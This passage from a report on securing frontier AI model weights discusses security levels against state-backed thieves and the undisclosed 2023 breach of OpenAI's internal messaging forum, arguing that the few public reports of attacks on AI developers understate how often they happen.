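The industry recommendations are more demanding. A developer with such models should be able to argue convincingly that stolen weights wouldn't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a top-tier state backed the thieves. Anthropic expects this to require roughly SL4 security. But RAND designed SL4 for OC4 operations, and weights that could automate AI research might well justify an OC5 operation. The policy allows for stricter security by tying it to the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible safety agreement, but its stated benchmark of roughly SL4 is one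 level too low for OC5.

One reason for stopping there is that RAND said in 2024 that SL5 wasn't yet achievable. Anthropic also says it can't commit to the recommendations alone, because if careful companies slowed down, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. But it promises to delay its own work as needed if it is clearly ahead of its competitors with a highly capable model. Other developers set their own standards, so Anthropic's policy can't show which attackers the rest of the industry is ready for.

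### A theft at OpenAI that stayed private

Developers could improve the public record by reporting attacks on themselves. In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where the company builds and stores its models. According to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a *New York Times* investigation carried by The Star, executives told staff that April but didn't tell the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

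They had two reasons: the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and they believed he or she was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. That belief may have been right, but outside investigators had no chance to test it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on the risks of future AI at OpenAI, wrote to the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other adversaries from stealing its secrets.

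The public learned of the theft in July 2024, about 15 months after the staff did, and only because two people spoke to reporters anonymously. OpenAI then told Business Insider that it had "identified and fixed" the security issue behind the breach. The news reports don't explain what the issue was or how the hacker got in. An analyst using them could map little to ATT&CK beyond the theft of data from a messaging system, and other developers couldn't check whether they had the same weakness.

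This intrusion passed the first stage of selection, detection, but not the second, publication. OpenAI's first reason for not disclosing it would apply to many similar thefts, because research discussions seldom contain customer data. One case can't show how often developers leave attacks undisclosed, but it makes the small number of published attacks on AI developers much weaker evidence that such attacks are rare.

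Some developers now support clearer rules. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) counts the unauthorised removal of a model's weights as a critical safety incident. That part of the definition wouldn't cover a repeat of the OpenAI theft, in which the hacker took only research discussions.
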